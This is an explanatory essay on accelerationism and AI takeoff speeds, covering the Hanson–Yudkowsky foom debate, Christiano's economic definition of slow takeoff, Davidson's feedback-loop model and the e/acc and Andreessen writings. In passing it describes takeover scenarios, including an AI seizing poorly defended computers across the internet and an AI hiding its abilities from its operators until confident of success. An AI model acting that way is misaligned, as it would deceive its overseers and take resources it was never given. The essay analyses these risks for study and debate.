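# Welcoming imminent AGI while denying a fast takeoff in accelerationist thought

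## Accelerationism and the questions of when, how fast and how suddenly

In debates about artificial intelligence, accelerationism is the view that AI and technology in general should advance as fast as possible, with few deliberate limits. Many accelerationists expect that within years AI will match people across most cognitive work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They look forward to new medicines, new science and much faster economic growth. Critics warn that people could lose control of such systems. Accelerationists often answer that AI will improve gradually, so people will notice and fix problems as they arise.

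It seems odd for the same person to say that AGI is close and will change nearly everything, and also that there will be time to sort out the problems. Whether these beliefs contradict each other depends on what "gradually" means, and people on both sides have used the word quite differently.

### Who the accelerationists are

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that formed in 2022 around Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account from Citation Needed, describes its core belief as the view that pushing technology forward at all costs is the only ethical choice, because the possible benefits far outweigh the risks. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought this outlook to a wider audience with a manifesto in October 2023. Citation Needed also says that e/acc and effective altruism, the movement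 behind much of the worry about AI risk, both assume AGI is imminent. If this critic's generalization is roughly right, the two camps did not mainly disagree about when AGI would arrive.

By 2026 the outlook had reached the White House. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Zachary Basu (2026) describes President Trump's "accelerationist AI doctrine" of moving fast, clearing away regulation, and treating China, not catastrophe, as the main threat. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, helped to build the doctrine, spent a year as Trump's AI czar, and now co-chairs the president's science council, where Andreessen also has a seat. In a September 2026 interview, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (reported by CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

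Accelerationists do not share a view about AI's speed, so claims about what they think of it need to be attributed to particular people. Some in e/acc hope for a technological singularity as soon as possible. Others, who seem more numerous, expect AI to bring the same kind of benefits as earlier technologies, only larger. They also disagree about slowing AI down. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves without stopping it. Sacks told them to "go ahead" and do it voluntarily, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) appeared the same month.

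### A date, a duration and a shape

"AGI will come soon", "AI will improve quickly after that" and "it will happen suddenly" can sound like one forecast. They are three.

A timeline is the length of time until AI reaches a given level, such as AGI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, usually superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans in nearly every domain. A fast takeoff lasts from hours to about a year, and a slow one lasts several years. Authors draw the line in different places, however, and one influential test of slow takeoff uses the growth of the world economy instead of a fixed length of time. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend.

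The three paths below are invented. Their dates are not forecasts.

| Invented path | AGI | Superintelligence | Timeline | Takeoff | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ramp | 2028 | 2036 | Short | Slow (eight years) | No |
| Steep ramp | 2028 | 2029 | Short | Fast (about a year) | No |
| Late jump | 2045 | 2045 | Long | Fast (weeks) | Yes |

Someone who expects the long ramp and someone who expects the steep ramp agree about when AGI will arrive. They also agree that progress will be smooth, with each system somewhat better than the last, but they would plan for very different 2030s. Someone who expects the late jump may sound relaxed about AI for two decades while expecting the most abrupt change of the three. Other combinations are possible, such as a sudden jump to human level followed by a decade of slow improvement. An answer to one question can be evidence about the others,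 but it does not settle them.

### Fast and continuous at once

The steep ramp is the path people most often overlook. Showing that AI progress tends to be continuous gives a reason to doubt the late jump, but it is easy to then argue as though only the long ramp remained.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay from June 2023, compares a gradual but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but too steep to ski. The essay explains a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which AI progresses quickly but without sudden jumps. It goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and Davidson's best guess for the step from there to superintelligence is one to twelve months.

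The steepness comes from a feedback loop. An AI that does 1% of the work of AI research speeds up the field slightly, which brings forward an AI that does 5%, and so on. Once AI can do all of the work, many copies can work at once, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Davidson then assumes that a doubling will take a hundred times as much work by the time AGI exists, or 4 million researcher-years, because researchers will have used up the easier discoveries. A tenth of the computing power that trained the AGI could then run about 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher. Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about one month, though dividing these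 figures gives closer to two weeks.

The weak point is the assumption that 100 million copies can all do something useful. Sceptics expect most of them to sit idle, waiting for long training runs to finish or for factories to make more chips. The model allows for such bottlenecks, and when Astral Codex Ten tried different settings, the explosion mostly still happened unless the bottlenecks were harsher than ordinary economic data suggest. But it did not happen under the model's own "conservative" preset, and nobody has data on an economy with 100 million disembodied researchers. The model's dates also look wrong now, since it assumed investors would recognise AI's importance in about 2034. It is more useful for showing how a smooth curve can be fast than for predicting what will happen. The scenario *AI 2027* also describes a steep ramp, with a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher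 and superintelligence arriving within months of one another.

The term "slow takeoff" has made the steep ramp harder to see, because writers on AI safety got into the habit of using it for any smooth takeoff, however quick. The blogger Raemon objects to this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, arguing that newcomers, including policymakers, will take "slow" to mean that AGI is far off. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to need less calendar time than a sharp one, since AI would be helping to build AI throughout and not only near the end. A commenter on the post adds that people had taken slow takeoff as a reason for optimism, because there would be time to fix things as AI grew more powerful. That inference is fair for the long ramp but not for the steep one.

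Steady progress in AI may look sudden to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone reports an improvement on a benchmark in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, though the growth rate is the same. The example illustrates an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a sudden takeoff, to the idea that continuous progress would give people warning. It works only if gains in usefulness are concentrated around the human level, which is disputed.

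### Why "AGI soon" and "slow takeoff" are compatible

A person can believe without contradiction that AGI will arrive by 2028 and that takeoff will be slow. There are even reasons to think that AGI arriving that early makes a slow takeoff more likely.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known argument for combining short timelines with a slow takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he treats timelines and takeoff speeds as a two-by-two matrix and calls this combination the safest quadrant. Part of his argument is about compute overhang, which is computing power that lies unused until a new method can exploit it all at once. If AGI research stalled for fifteen years while chip factories kept running, the first group to find the right method could apply it to an enormous stock of hardware, and the result might resemble a late, sudden jump in capability. If developers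 use hardware as it is produced, less of it accumulates. Altman also thinks that coordination is easier on a short timeline, and that a slower takeoff leaves more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

Altman is not an accelerationist in the sense used here. He promises growing caution as AGI approaches and expects that AGI developers will need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". He also calls one quadrant the safest without predicting that the world is in it, and he expects the final stages of the transition to go "pretty quickly", even if it starts slowly. A reader of the essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, wondered whether Altman was rationalizing what he wanted to do anyway, and pointed out that the release of ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines while making coordination worse. That seems a strong reply to the point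 about coordination, but it does not refute the point about overhang.

The feedback loop links an early date to a smooth approach in a different way. If weak AI already helps a little with AI research, AGI arrives earlier and more smoothly than it would if AI were no help until the end. But this is not much comfort, since the same loop also makes later progress faster.

### The argument in numbered steps

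The tension comes in with a further belief, that change will be slow compared with people's ability to respond. Written out, the reassuring argument runs:

1. AGI will arrive soon, and it will transform science and the economy.
2. The takeoff that follows will be slow. It will last several years and contain no discontinuity.
3. Change during those years will be slow relative to people's ability to respond, so they will find and fix each serious problem before it does harm that they cannot undo.
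4. Therefore people can correct AI's problems as they appear, and no deliberate brake on its progress is necessary.

Premises 1 and 2 together describe the long ramp. Premise 2 makes one claim about duration and another about shape. Evidence that progress is continuous supports only the claim about shape, so using it to support the whole premise overlooks the steep ramp, in which progress is continuous but fast.

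Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because it compares how fast AI changes with how fast engineers, companies, courts and legislatures can correct problems. The correction lag is the time from when a problem appears to when an effective response is in force. If the lag is two years, the long ramp allows four rounds of correction and the steep ramp allows none. Even the long ramp's eight years could be too short if the lag is longer or if most of the change comes near the end.

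There is a real case for premise 3. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, a slow takeoff would make it obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate. People could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to get involved, so nobody would have to get everything right in advance. AI may also speed up the response. Altman, for example, plans to have AI help people check the output of more complex models. But Astral Codex Ten also expects a slow takeoff to be as muddled as any other economic and political contest, with many chances to influence events and nobody in control of them.

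Premise 1 makes premise 3 harder to satisfy, because the more AI changes in a given number of years, the more there is to respond to. In 2026, the White House considered a 90-day review of the most advanced models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned, according to Basu, that three months was an eternity in frontier AI. They were worried about China overtaking American laboratories and were not making a forecast about takeoff. Still, it is hard to believe both that three months is an eternity for AI developers and that governments, which seldom write a rule in that time, will keep up.

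Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that slowing down is never the right response to a problem. OpenAI has not assumed this. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it leaves open whether the whole field should slow development as systems get closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its successors.

Not every accelerationist's case depends on denying a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks AI is extremely unlikely to escape human control, or that American restraint would only give China the lead, can oppose slowing AI development however fast takeoff turns out to be.

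### How the bar for AGI changes the answer

People mean very different things by AGI, and the definition they choose affects both premise 1 and premise 2. Suppose one person uses the word for AI that can do 20% of jobs, and another for AI that can do all cognitive work as well as a human professional. On Davidson's figures, if both expect the same curve of AI progress, the first person expects AGI about three years earlier than the second, followed by a takeoff of three to four years. The second expects a takeoff of one to twelve months. They will argue about whether takeoff is slow or fast even though they expect the same events in the same years.

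A low bar therefore makes it easier to hold both that AGI is near and that takeoff will be slow, since systems that meet a high bar come later and have less distance left to cover. Altman's definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", is towards the high end, which may be part of why he expects the last stretch to go quickly. The reasoning goes wrong when a speaker switches bars partway, announcing AGI by the high bar but counting the years of adjustment from the low one.

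Lowering the bar for AGI does not support premise 3. Davidson's curve is just as steep in the last year before superintelligence whether one says AGI arrived at the start of that year or three years before it, and regulators and safety teams have the same number of months to work with.

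## How fast and slow takeoff were defined, 1965–2021

The idea of a fast takeoff is older than the term. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, begins with a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

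The reasoning explains why there might be a loop but not how fast it would run. A machine could take ten years or ten minutes to build its successor and still fit the description. The reasoning also applies whether one laboratory owns the machine or thousands of firms own similar ones. Much of the later debate about takeoff has concerned speed and ownership.

### What Yudkowsky meant by foom

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts and some of the comments. When Hanson seemed to credit Yudkowsky with the idea of a self-improving mind, Yudkowsky pointed back to Good.

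In early December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that at some point in the development of AI, "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability". He said "fast" meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. "Foom", a sound effect for an explosion, meant an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He thought this technology would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

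That sentence contains two claims. "Fast" refers to speed, and "local" means that one AI, or one project, pulls far ahead of everyone else. Either could be true without the other. AI systems everywhere might improve enormously within weeks by sharing advances, or one project might pull ahead of the world over ten years. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

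Ten days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his positions without defending them. He expected a foom to take "weeks or hours", but one of the listed positions was that his core argument did not depend on it lasting a week and would also hold if it took two years. Showing that takeoff will last two years would therefore contradict the original definition without resolving most of Yudkowsky's worry.

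Hanson replied in the comments that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". One commenter thought that a longer foom was less likely to stay local, because a second AI might begin its own. Another thought that an AI on an upward curve would look like a toy for most of the two years and become alarming only near the end. Unless outsiders can see a two-year takeoff happening and recognise it, they do not have two years to correct problems as they appear.

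### Why he expected it to be fast

Yudkowsky starts by observing that, for most of history, whatever was doing the improving stayed much the same while its products got better. Natural selection produced better brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate. Human brains, which have changed little since, then produced knowledge and technology at a roughly exponential rate. An AI that rewrote its own thinking algorithms would instead be improving the thing that does the improving.

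Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on how much has already accumulated, *dy*/*dt* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Yudkowsky used the example to show that feeding a process's output back into its input can change the shape of the curve, so past growth may be a poor guide to future growth. He did not believe that an equation like this could describe a self-improving AI.

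Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that the self-improvement loop should either peter out or "go foom", meaning accelerate explosively. A compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient machine code, can for example optimize itself once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and then no more. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, managed a few rounds of improvement before it stalled. A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength to keep progress at a human pace, which Yudkowsky compared to flying through a keyhole.

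A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* correctly objected that the equation contains no "keyhole", since *m* can take any value. The quantity doubles every 0.69/*m* years, so it doubles every four years if *m* is 0.17, every year if *m* is 0.69, and every day if *m* is about 250. We can't predict the doubling time from the equation alone.

Yudkowsky called the target small for a different reason. He said people mistake their own timescale for the natural one, much as they might forget that temperatures they can live in are rare in the universe. *What I Think, If Not Why* gives the example of a processor running at two billion cycles a second, which can perform about 10^15 operations in sequence in a week and about 10^19 in a century, a difference of only four powers of ten.

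That range is narrow if the speed of takeoff could fall anywhere across a much larger one, but it is not obvious why we should treat the speed as a random draw. As another commenter pointed out, humans would do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and the AI would still rely on the human economy for parts. This seems the better argument about the early stages. A process that begins at a human pace and then speeds up has to pass through the intermediate speeds, and the important question is how long it spends at them.

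Writers also disagreed about diminishing returns. One critic argued that research within a single field typically needs exponentially growing effort to maintain the same rate of progress, and gave computer chips as an example. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence, and that a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This is some evidence against the idea that progress stalls below the human level, but it gives much less information about what happens above it.

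*Hard Takeoff* also describes jumps that do not depend on self-improvement. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to carry out its planned changes. It then gets 10,000 times as much hardware, either by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or by finding a legal way to rent more. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would run on the larger stock of machines. Yudkowsky compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. The example is an early version of the compute overhang that Altman later worried about. It depends on the AI starting small, so an AI that already fills some of the world's largest data centres would have less to gain.

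### Hanson's objection to "local"

Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince anybody that this could work.

The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about many details, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought that rivals copy one another's ideas, especially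 when they share technical standards, and that this was why early farmers and industrialists gained a smaller lead over their competitors than the first living things did.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak because it ran through human brains, which the team could not redesign. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would not have this limit. Hanson's example is therefore quite informative about a future in which AI is one more tool for human researchers, but less so about one in which AI does the research alone.

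Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10%. Yudkowsky himself called it "likely" in December. Hanson also expected simulations of scanned human brains to arrive before hand-coded AI. That order now looks improbable, but his argument about leaks and small insights does not depend on it.

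Hanson expected another sharp increase in the rate of economic growth because the arrival of humans, farming and industry had each brought one. Yudkowsky described Hanson's estimate as an economy that doubles every month, which would mean output growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson corrected other parts of the description but not that figure. Astral Codex Ten later described Hanson as the original gradualist, for whom AI would transform the world over decades as one invention led to another. That fits his account of how inventions accumulate, but monthly doubling would not be gradual for the people who have to govern such an economy.

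In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson restated his view that research on economic growth offered the best categories for thinking about AI. The next influential definition of slow takeoff measured takeoff speed by economic growth.

### Christiano's test

By the mid-2010s "slow" and "fast" had several meanings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. On that scale Yudkowsky's two-year foom would be moderate. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, counts anything from years to decades as soft and notes that people casually use "foom" for takeoff in general. AI Impacts also observed that it was usually unclear what had to happen for a takeoff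 to have occurred.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff in terms of world output. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and similarly expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2.

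| Time for world output to double | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The first row is roughly the present. The third row is the milestone of a "slow" takeoff, and the world economy has never come close to it. According to a commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, US output has never doubled in less than about 15 years, a growth rate of 4.7% a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would grow four times as fast as that for four years, and then faster still.

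Christiano expected this because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore thought somebody would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. The very powerful AI would still transform the world, and he suggested that it might raise growth to 50% a year, years before growth reached 100%. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. He was not certain of any of this. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, learned from talking to him that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

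The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates more than how long anything lasts. Under it, takeoff is fast if growth skips a stage. AI Impacts searched economic history for skipped stages, and the period it identified included the years between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. This result favours Christiano if AI behaves like earlier economic change.

A takeoff can count as slow and still be very steep. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can do anything a human worker can, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table applies this model to an economy in which human output grows by 3% a year, using arbitrary units and rounded figures.

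| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, before its first one-year doubling, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But growth in year 1 is no higher than in an ordinary boom. A government that waited until growth was clearly unprecedented would probably start acting in year 2 or 3, and by year 5 AI would be producing three times as much as all human workers. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can therefore be the steep ramp and does not guarantee enough time to correct mistakes.

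### Sooner or later

Christiano wrote in an essay that a slow takeoff "seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". In September 2021, after Yudkowsky had commented on the essay passage by passage, he and Christiano went through it together (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). This was the first phrase Yudkowsky criticized, and he called it disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come earlier only relative to the moment when superintelligence becomes possible, and people who disagree about takeoff also disagree about when that will be.

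An example with invented dates shows how both descriptions can be right. In 2021, Ann expects a fast takeoff, with little change until superintelligence arrives in 2035. Ben expects a slow one, with large effects from 2034 and superintelligence in 2045. Ben therefore expects eleven years of upheaval before superintelligence and Ann expects almost none, which is Christiano's point. But Ann expects the world to be transformed within fourteen years of 2021 and Ben within twenty-four, so Ben sounds more relaxed. Yudkowsky was describing how the two camps' forecasts usually differed, while Christiano was describing what follows if the date of superintelligence stays fixed and only the approach to it changes.

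Christiano's definition is the more demanding one for someone who believes that AGI is near and takeoff will be slow. Suppose a person expects the first one-year doubling of world output to finish six years from now. For takeoff to be slow by his definition, a four-year doubling must finish within five years, so it must begin within one. A short timeline and a slow takeoff together imply enormous economic change almost immediately, which makes them a poor basis for arguing that most decisions can wait.

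Yudkowsky also objected to the way the essay described his side. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said he did not expect 3,000% growth at any point. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, all at once.

### What each expected people to see

Christiano expected AI to make the world strange before the most powerful systems arrived, and thought everyone would probably be "freaking out" by then. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until the end. He said people would always be able to look back and find an earlier system that was nearly as good, but that it might have had very little effect on the world. For example, an hour before physicists at the University of Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, they had a pile that could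 almost do it.

He gave several reasons why better AI might not show up in economic figures. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads after the technology works. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when approval and manufacturing take most of the time. And an AI that wanted to act against its operators would have reason to hide its abilities until it was confident of success. The first two apply even to harmless AI and are a serious problem for a test based on economic output. Later work has tried other measures. Davidson, for Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone is using it for them yet.

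Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more fundamentally about whether small improvements in design lead to small improvements in usefulness. Yudkowsky's main example was that chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a large and easy gain could go unused for millions of years. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would take such a gain as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but thought the example still showed that a small change in design could produce many abilities at once. He thought Christiano had explained away the chimpanzee example and then assumed that progress would be smooth.

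Alexander found Christiano's reply convincing enough to put little weight on the chimpanzee example. He compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would never have left that gap. The reply does not show that AI progress will be smooth, and other technologies provide examples for both sides. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, while DeepMind's AlphaGo was far ahead of the trend for Go programs.

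Neither man's forecast was easy to check in 2021, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth right up to the end and Christiano expected it until the four-year doubling began. Such a doubling would show that Yudkowsky was wrong if it happened first, but if he is right, the decisive evidence will come too late for anyone to use.

The disagreement affected what people should prepare for. In Astral Codex Ten's account, a fast takeoff would give much less warning and time to experiment than a slow one, and transformative AI might arrive while conventional wisdom still held that it was thirty years away. Researchers would have to finish making the AI safe beforehand, without trial and error on anything similar. The one advantage is that whoever built the first such AI would control the whole process and could do everything right without lobbying a government. Alexander concluded that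 the slower a takeoff people expect, the more effort they should put into being able to steer governments and companies, and the less into getting every technical detail right in advance.

A person who expects a slow takeoff therefore has a reason to build up that ability now rather than assume it will be there when needed. Yudkowsky doubted that a visible warning would produce the response that people who worry about AI imagine. His example was Covid, which had spread in fairly predictable waves. The world was alarmed, he said, but the American drug regulator kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He added that this was not an argument about takeoff speed, and it applies to a slow takeoff as much as to a fast one.

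## Welcoming AGI while rejecting a sudden explosion, 2022–2023

Yudkowsky and Christiano wrote for people who already worried about AI. The accelerationists who appeared less than a year later had a different audience. In their early texts they promised a great deal from AI, but gave no dates and wrote almost nothing about how quickly it would improve after reaching human level. They mostly rejected the idea that AI would turn against people. Sam Altman, who did not belong to e/acc, made the most explicit argument of those years for wanting AGI soon and a slow takeoff afterwards.

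### The e/acc notes of 2022

"Beff Jezos" introduced effective accelerationism in a tweet in May 2022, and the replies ranged from approval to bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In July, Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) set out the movement's reasoning in a list of short points.

Jezos and bayeslord begin with physics. As they describe the physicist Jeremy England's work, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, which helps it to survive and copy itself. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. On this account, life spreads because many organisms use up energy faster than a few do, and intelligence helps organisms find more of it. They also treat companies and states as larger organisms made up of people, and they regard capitalism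 as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these are most useful to civilization. They want e/acc to speed up this whole process.

AI has a small part in this. The authors use the term AGI only when describing their opponents. They look forward to intelligence that no longer depends on biology and spreads beyond the solar system, but they don't promise particular medicines or rates of economic growth, or name a year.

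Jezos and bayeslord come closest to a view on speed when they say they want to hasten the "technocapital singularity", the limit they think this process of adaptation is approaching. Wanting the singularity to come early leaves the length of takeoff open. If it were ten years away, AGI might arrive after two years and begin an eight-year takeoff, or arrive after nine years and begin a one-year takeoff. They do not say which they expect or would prefer.

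They argue that civilization should adapt by itself as new conditions appear, because regulators cannot predict or control anything so complicated. They support this with a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which means that a population whose members differ more in fitness will improve faster.

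Suppose half of an economy is firms that do not grow and half is firms that grow by 20% a year, so average growth is 10%. After a year, the growing firms make up 54.5% of the economy, and average growth has risen to 10.9%. If half the firms instead shrink by 10% a year and the other half grow by 30%, average growth also starts at 10%, but it rises to 13.6% after a year. Doubling the spread in growth rates makes the rise in average growth four times as large. If a regulator required all the firms to behave alike, average growth would stop rising in this way.

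This is a fair argument for letting people try different things, but it doesn't show that markets can adapt to AI in time. The improvement in the example takes a year because good firms need time to displace bad ones. If AI changed the conditions for success every month, last year's winners might be the wrong firms. The process also depends on some firms failing, which is acceptable when failure means bankruptcy but much less so when it means irreversible harm. Jezos and bayeslord describe e/acc as having faith in the process, but they don't compare how fast markets adapt with how fast AI progresses.

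Others have objected to deriving ethics from physics. One reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if everything the doctor said about nitrogen were true, it would not be a reason to let her die.

### Did e/acc want a fast takeoff?

In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic says e/acc's supporters believe that the universe exists to produce entropy as quickly as possible and that people should adopt the same aim. The critic adds that when people call this a fallacy, the supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless.

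Jezos and bayeslord did not write in their notes that a takeoff of one year would be better than one of eight, though this seems to follow if the singularity is good and sooner is better. They might not accept it, because they value competition among many firms and states, and a takeoff inside one laboratory would leave very little of that. They would presumably dislike what Yudkowsky called a local foom, even if they had no objection to a fast takeoff.

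A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the main disagreement was over whether markets naturally push AI towards good behaviour. According to this reader, Jezos did not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would have less value. That explains why Jezos would think such a world bad, but not why it wouldn't happen. The notes do give a reason of sorts, that intelligence without consciousness would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Even if this were true, it would not help humans much, since a conscious AI could also displace them. Someone who trusts markets this far has little need to ask how fast takeoff will be, which may be why the notes don't discuss it.

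### What Andreessen promised in June 2023

Andreessen wrote much more about what AI would do for ordinary people. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He also expected productivity to grow much faster, new medicines to multiply, and commanders with better advice to make fewer deadly mistakes in war. He thought people would be able to take on challenges as large as curing all diseases and interstellar travel.

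He gave no dates for any of this. He wrote that AI's contribution to human intelligence had already begun and would "accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it", but he did not discuss AGI or AI that improves itself. He expected fast progress starting from the chatbots of 2023, not from human-level AI, so his statement would fit either a gradual or a fast takeoff.

Andreessen did not deny a fast takeoff, and his case against fearing AI did not require him to. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more wishes than a toaster, so the idea that it would decide to kill people is a "category error". If he is right, the argument holds whether a takeoff lasts a week or twenty years.

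The argument is weakest where it infers that people will control AI because AI is not alive. A chess program is not alive and wants nothing in the human sense, but it reliably defeats its opponent. People who worry about AI are mostly concerned with what a very capable system would do, and it could do harm without resembling an animal fighting to survive. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, accused him of a related bait and switch, in which AI is infinitely compassionate when Andreessen describes the benefits but only code when he answers the dangers.

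Andreessen had a better point when he asked what evidence would count against the fear and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend until the end, so growth figures could not have shown in time that he was wrong. But the lack of a good warning sign is also a problem for anyone who plans to fix problems only after they appear.

### An economic takeoff would be welcome

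Andreessen came closest to the question of takeoff when he wrote about jobs. In the essay, published by his firm a16z, he asked readers to suppose that machines replaced all existing human labour. He didn't use the term AGI, but such machines would be at least as capable. He expected productivity to take off at a rate "far beyond any historical precedent". Prices would fall almost to zero, people would spend the savings on other things, and entrepreneurs would rush to create new industries that employed both people and AI. If AI then took those jobs as well, the cycle would begin again, an outcome he welcomed with the words "We should be so lucky".

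So Andreessen welcomed a steep economic takeoff, though only as a hypothetical. He did not say how long it would last, so it could count as either slow or fast by Christiano's test.

In October, Andreessen (2023) added a guarantee in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that there would be work for people however good technology became. He based this on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. An AI might be a hundred times as good as a person at law and ten times as good at gardening. If computing power is limited, using the AI for gardening leaves less of it for law, where its advantage is greater, so it makes sense to use the AI for law and pay the person to garden.

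The principle gives people something to do, but it doesn't determine their wages. If a machine can do a day's gardening for $5, nobody needs to pay a person more than $5 for it. The price of the machine's time depends on how scarce computing power and robots are, so a rapid build-up of both would push the person's wage down. Andreessen could reply that $5 would buy a great deal once prices had collapsed. He may be right in the long run, but rent and mortgages would not necessarily fall as fast as wages, and the quicker the takeoff, the more it would matter whether wages fell first.

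### Fixing problems as they appear

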